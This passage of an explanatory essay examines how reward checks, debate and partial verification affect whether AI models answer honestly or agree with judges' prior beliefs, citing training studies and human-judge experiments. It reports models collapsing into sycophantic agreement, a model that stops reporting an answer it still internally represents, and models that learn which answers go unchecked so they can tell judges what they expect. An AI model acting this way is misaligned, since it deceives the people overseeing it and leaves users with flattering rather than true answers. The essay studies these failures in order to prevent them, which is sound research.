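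The simple rule predicted the results well. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models in seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run above the threshold ended with the model abandoning honest answers. In some runs just below it, the model also kept answering honestly, because practice made its proofs or examples valid more often, which raised p. When they instead rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, every run below the threshold collapsed in this way. In one of the logic settings, a simple classifier applied to a collapsed model's internal activity could still pick out the true answer, so the model had stopped reporting something it still represented.

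Raising the reward for checked results helped only up to a point. When pr was three times b, both coding models called about half of the correct functions buggy. The tenfold weight in the calculation above need not have this effect, because it rewards whichever answer turns out to be correct, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for only one of the two verdicts. But many real checks are one-sided too. A reader can prove a citation is fake much more easily than she can prove an answer is right, and a company that gives a large reward for proven faults may get a model that finds fault with everything.

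They also found that a model can stay honest under a reward that would not have made it honest. They trained one logic model with a high rate of checking, then cut the rate to below the original threshold. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When the same model trained at the lower rate from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to no more than 47% by the end. A company might therefore check most intensively early in training.

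### Sound checks that the model can't predict

The 31% threshold applies when the checks are always right. Random mistakes raise it modestly, to about 36% if the pharmacologist gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whichever answer she is checking. But if she looks up the interaction in a leaflet that repeats the mistaken warning the contractor remembers, her check also rewards the misconception, and checking more answers makes the problem worse.

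The calculation also assumes that the answerer can't tell which answers the company will check. Suppose half the questions are programming problems, of which the company checks 80%, and half are about medicines, of which it checks none. It checks 40% of answers overall, which is more than 31%. If the judge and the answerer have the same probabilities as before on every question, the three obvious policies earn:

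| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always give the judge's answer | 0.44 |
| Always give its own answer | 0.56 |
| Give its own answer on programming and the judge's on medicines | 0.76 |

The mixed policy earns the most reward, so the company has to exceed the threshold separately for every kind of question that the model can recognise. Testing more code won't make up for unchecked medical answers. The company could, however, have a pharmacologist check a random 1 in 20 of the medical answers and give those results ten times the weight.

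### Does training on mathematics and code carry over?

Companies do much of their checking where it is easiest. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program compares a model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and rewards the model if the result is correct. Companies hope that a model trained this way will learn a general habit of working out the truth instead of a separate policy for each subject.

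Results from models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training give little support to this hope. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports how often the model OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 objections, ranging from a mild query to a demand that the model admit a mistake. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning on example answers and 32% after preference training. The rate stayed about the same through a final stage with automatically checked rewards.

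Its predecessor, OLMo-2, got worse, abandoning correct answers more often after each training stage when a user replied that the answer didn't seem right, without giving a reason or an alternative (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) identifies the last of these stages as the one with verifiable rewards. Another model, Tülu 3, did so most often after fine-tuning and less often after preference training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) looked at other habits Tülu 3 had picked up from its fine-tuning examples. Later training, including training with verifiable rewards, strengthened some and weakened others without a clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them.

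These are before-and-after comparisons of a few fairly small models, so they can't show what verifiable rewards would do in a different pipeline. But there is reason to expect little transfer, because an ordinary mathematics problem doesn't include anyone's opinion. A model that would abandon its answer if a user objected scores as well as one that wouldn't, so the reward does nothing to discourage giving in. Checks can discourage agreement only on prompts where agreeing leads to a wrong answer, as it often did in Wei and colleagues' training examples.

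In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) aimed the checks more directly at false claims. They took 3,026 statements from mathematics papers, made a subtly false version of each, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for correctly labelling statements as true or false. On 400 new statements, half of them false, the model was right 64% of the time, compared with 48% before training. But it also rejected more than half of the true statements, up from 38.5%. On a separate benchmark of 61 false statements that tests for mathematical sycophancy, its score rose only from 14.6% to 19.5%, which could easily be chance. So even within mathematics, learning to label false statements did not clearly stop the model from going along with them.

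Verifiable rewards could also help indirectly, because companies use them to train models to reason before they answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning generally made final answers less sycophantic. In some cases, though, the models used it to justify agreement in misleading ways, with one-sided arguments or calculation errors. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that reasoning made three models less likely to retreat from a correct answer into uncertainty, but did not consistently reduce wrong answers that matched the user's belief. A judge who can't check an answer may find sycophancy harder to spot when it comes with plausible reasoning.

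### A proof that nobody has to find plausible

Computer-checked mathematics is an example of full verification. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts discussed that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The conjecture was that on any polyhedron, a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions, the number of edges you need to follow from one corner to any other never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. The disproof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs.

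Lean can check a proof only if someone writes it in a formal language. It then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof might refute a conjecture that a mathematician was 90% sure was true, but her opinion has no effect on whether it passes. If a company rewarded a model for proofs that pass, the model would gain nothing by guessing what mathematicians believe.

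People must still judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that is usually a much smaller job than following the proof. A formal proof can't settle the contractor's question, because it can't establish what amoxicillin does in the body.

### Checking part of an answer

Most checks fall well short of a formal proof. A judge might look up two of an answer's sources, or follow one step of its reasoning, and still not know whether the conclusion is right. Even so, a fairly weak check can reverse a 70% prior against an answer B. Suppose the sources of correct answers pass a quick check 90% of the time and those of wrong answers 30% of the time. If B's sources pass, then by Bayes' rule the judge's odds on B rise from 3:7 to 9:7, so she now thinks B is 56% likely. The same check could not reverse a 90% prior, because correct answers would have to pass more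 than nine times as often as wrong ones.

Training can also make a partial check less informative. If the company rewards answers that pass a check of their sources, the model may learn to find respectable sources for wrong answers too. As the pass rates for right and wrong answers converge, the judge has to rely more on her prior.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without expertise can check a model's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

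Participants got 74% of the answers right without the list and 73% with it, while GPT-4 alone got 75%, so they would have done about as well by accepting everything it told them. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for those. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. That is good evidence only if a search would probably have found a contradiction, and these questions were so specialised that it often wouldn't have.

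These judges were misled because they believed the model is usually right, not because they had their own opinions about surgery or Lojban. In training, judges with that belief would favour whatever the model already says. The model would have no reason to learn about the judges, but they would also accept its mistakes.

### Debate before judges with prior beliefs

Having two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge can also make answers easier to check. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge may only need to assess the points on which they disagree. In a pilot study with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues tried a minimal version, showing some participants a single AI-written argument for each side. Participants who chatted with a model without seeing these arguments were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw them and 75% for the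 model alone.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested longer debates on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side chosen at random. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

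The sessions with a single adviser show what an adviser would gain by matching the judge. The table gives the share of sessions in which the judge ended up agreeing with the adviser.

| | Judge began with the correct answer | Judge began with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the correct answer | 90% | 75% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 51% | 81% |

An adviser that wanted only to win would do best to argue for whatever the judge already believed, whether the judge was right or wrong. When the judge was wrong, however, the advantage was only 6 points across 173 sessions, so it could be chance. A truthful adviser changed these judges' minds three times out of four. The more serious problem was that judges gave up a correct answer about half the time when an adviser argued for a false one.

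Debate made judges with mainstream views much less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. They did so in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser. Debate helped less when judges started out confident in a wrong answer. Only a third of those who rated their confidence at 70% or more ended up with the right answer, so the debater defending the judge's mistake won two thirds of those debates. If a company trained debaters to win, the truthful side would still lose most often when judges were most confident in a wrong answer.

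In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 507 people, most of whom judged a single debate or took part in a group decision about one. The debates covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a session with a single adviser. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but part of it only brought judges up to the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3%.

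AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges a false belief in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the correct answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, so the debate reinforced the mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Companies that would use AI judges to save money can't assume that debate will correct the judges' false beliefs.

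### How far judges can stretch a few checks

A company that can afford only a few checks might combine them with many cheap judgements. It could use the checked answers to measure how far off the judges are on average, then correct the unchecked scores accordingly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much checking this can save when estimating a model's accuracy.

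Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the company still needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many checks as it would without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of checks.

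The saving is often much smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge is equally likely to err on its right and wrong answers. Without a judge, the company would check 1,000 answers. With unlimited judgements, it could get equally precise results from about this many:

| Accuracy of the judge's verdicts | Checked answers needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 940 |
| 90% | 610 |
| 95% | 390 |
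| 99% | 100 |

The judge from the running example, who is right 70% of the time, saves the company only about 60 checks in 1,000. Dorner and colleagues found that the possible savings on two standard benchmarks almost never exceeded a factor of two, except when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit also applies to human judges, including crowdworkers. It doesn't apply where judging an answer is much easier than producing it, since the judge can then be more accurate than the model.

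The theorem is about measuring a model, so it doesn't mean that a company must check half of its training answers. If a model is right about 90% of the time, a company needs about 865 randomly chosen checks to measure its accuracy to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, however many answers the model writes. The share of training answers that the company must check for honesty to earn more reward than agreement depends on g, d and w, and can be as low as 4%. The theorem also doesn't predict how well a model will generalise from the answers that the company did check.

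Checks also matter for training because remedies such as discounting the judge's prior depend on knowing how often a model or a judge is right about a given kind of question. Once models are more accurate than their judges, that knowledge has to come mostly from checks, and no number of unchecked labels can replace them.

### Questions that no check may reach

The company can verify some answers by waiting, such as a forecast of next month's inflation. It can avoid the delay by asking about events whose outcomes it already knows but which are too recent to appear in the model's training text.

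This doesn't work for a forecast about the year 2100. A company could reward a model for accurate short-range forecasts and hope that it uses the same methods for long-range ones, but the date is usually in the question, so the model can tell which forecasts will never affect its reward in training. It could give its honest forecast for next month but tell judges what they expect to hear about 2100. Checking intermediate predictions helps if the long-range forecast implies them. For instance, a forecast of rapid population decline by 2100 may imply a number of births in 2030 that can be checked. But forecasts that differ greatly about 2100 may imply almost the same numbers for 2030.

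Contested moral questions are even harder, because people disagree about what would count as a correct answer, or whether there is one. If m is zero, the answer the judge finds more plausible gets a higher reward, whatever the weights. Experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Feng and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic on subjective tasks than on objective ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used an AI judge for debates on subjective questions, found that the judge's prior beliefs had a significant influence.

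Peer prediction might still get a model to report its own view on such a question, but it would not show whether that view is right. A company can also check the facts a moral argument relies on. If an answer defends assisted dying partly by citing what happened in countries that legalised it, a judge who opposes the practice can look up the figures and give credit if they are accurate. But she may accept every figure and still think the conclusion is wrong. If she also grades the conclusion, the model will score higher by agreeing with her.
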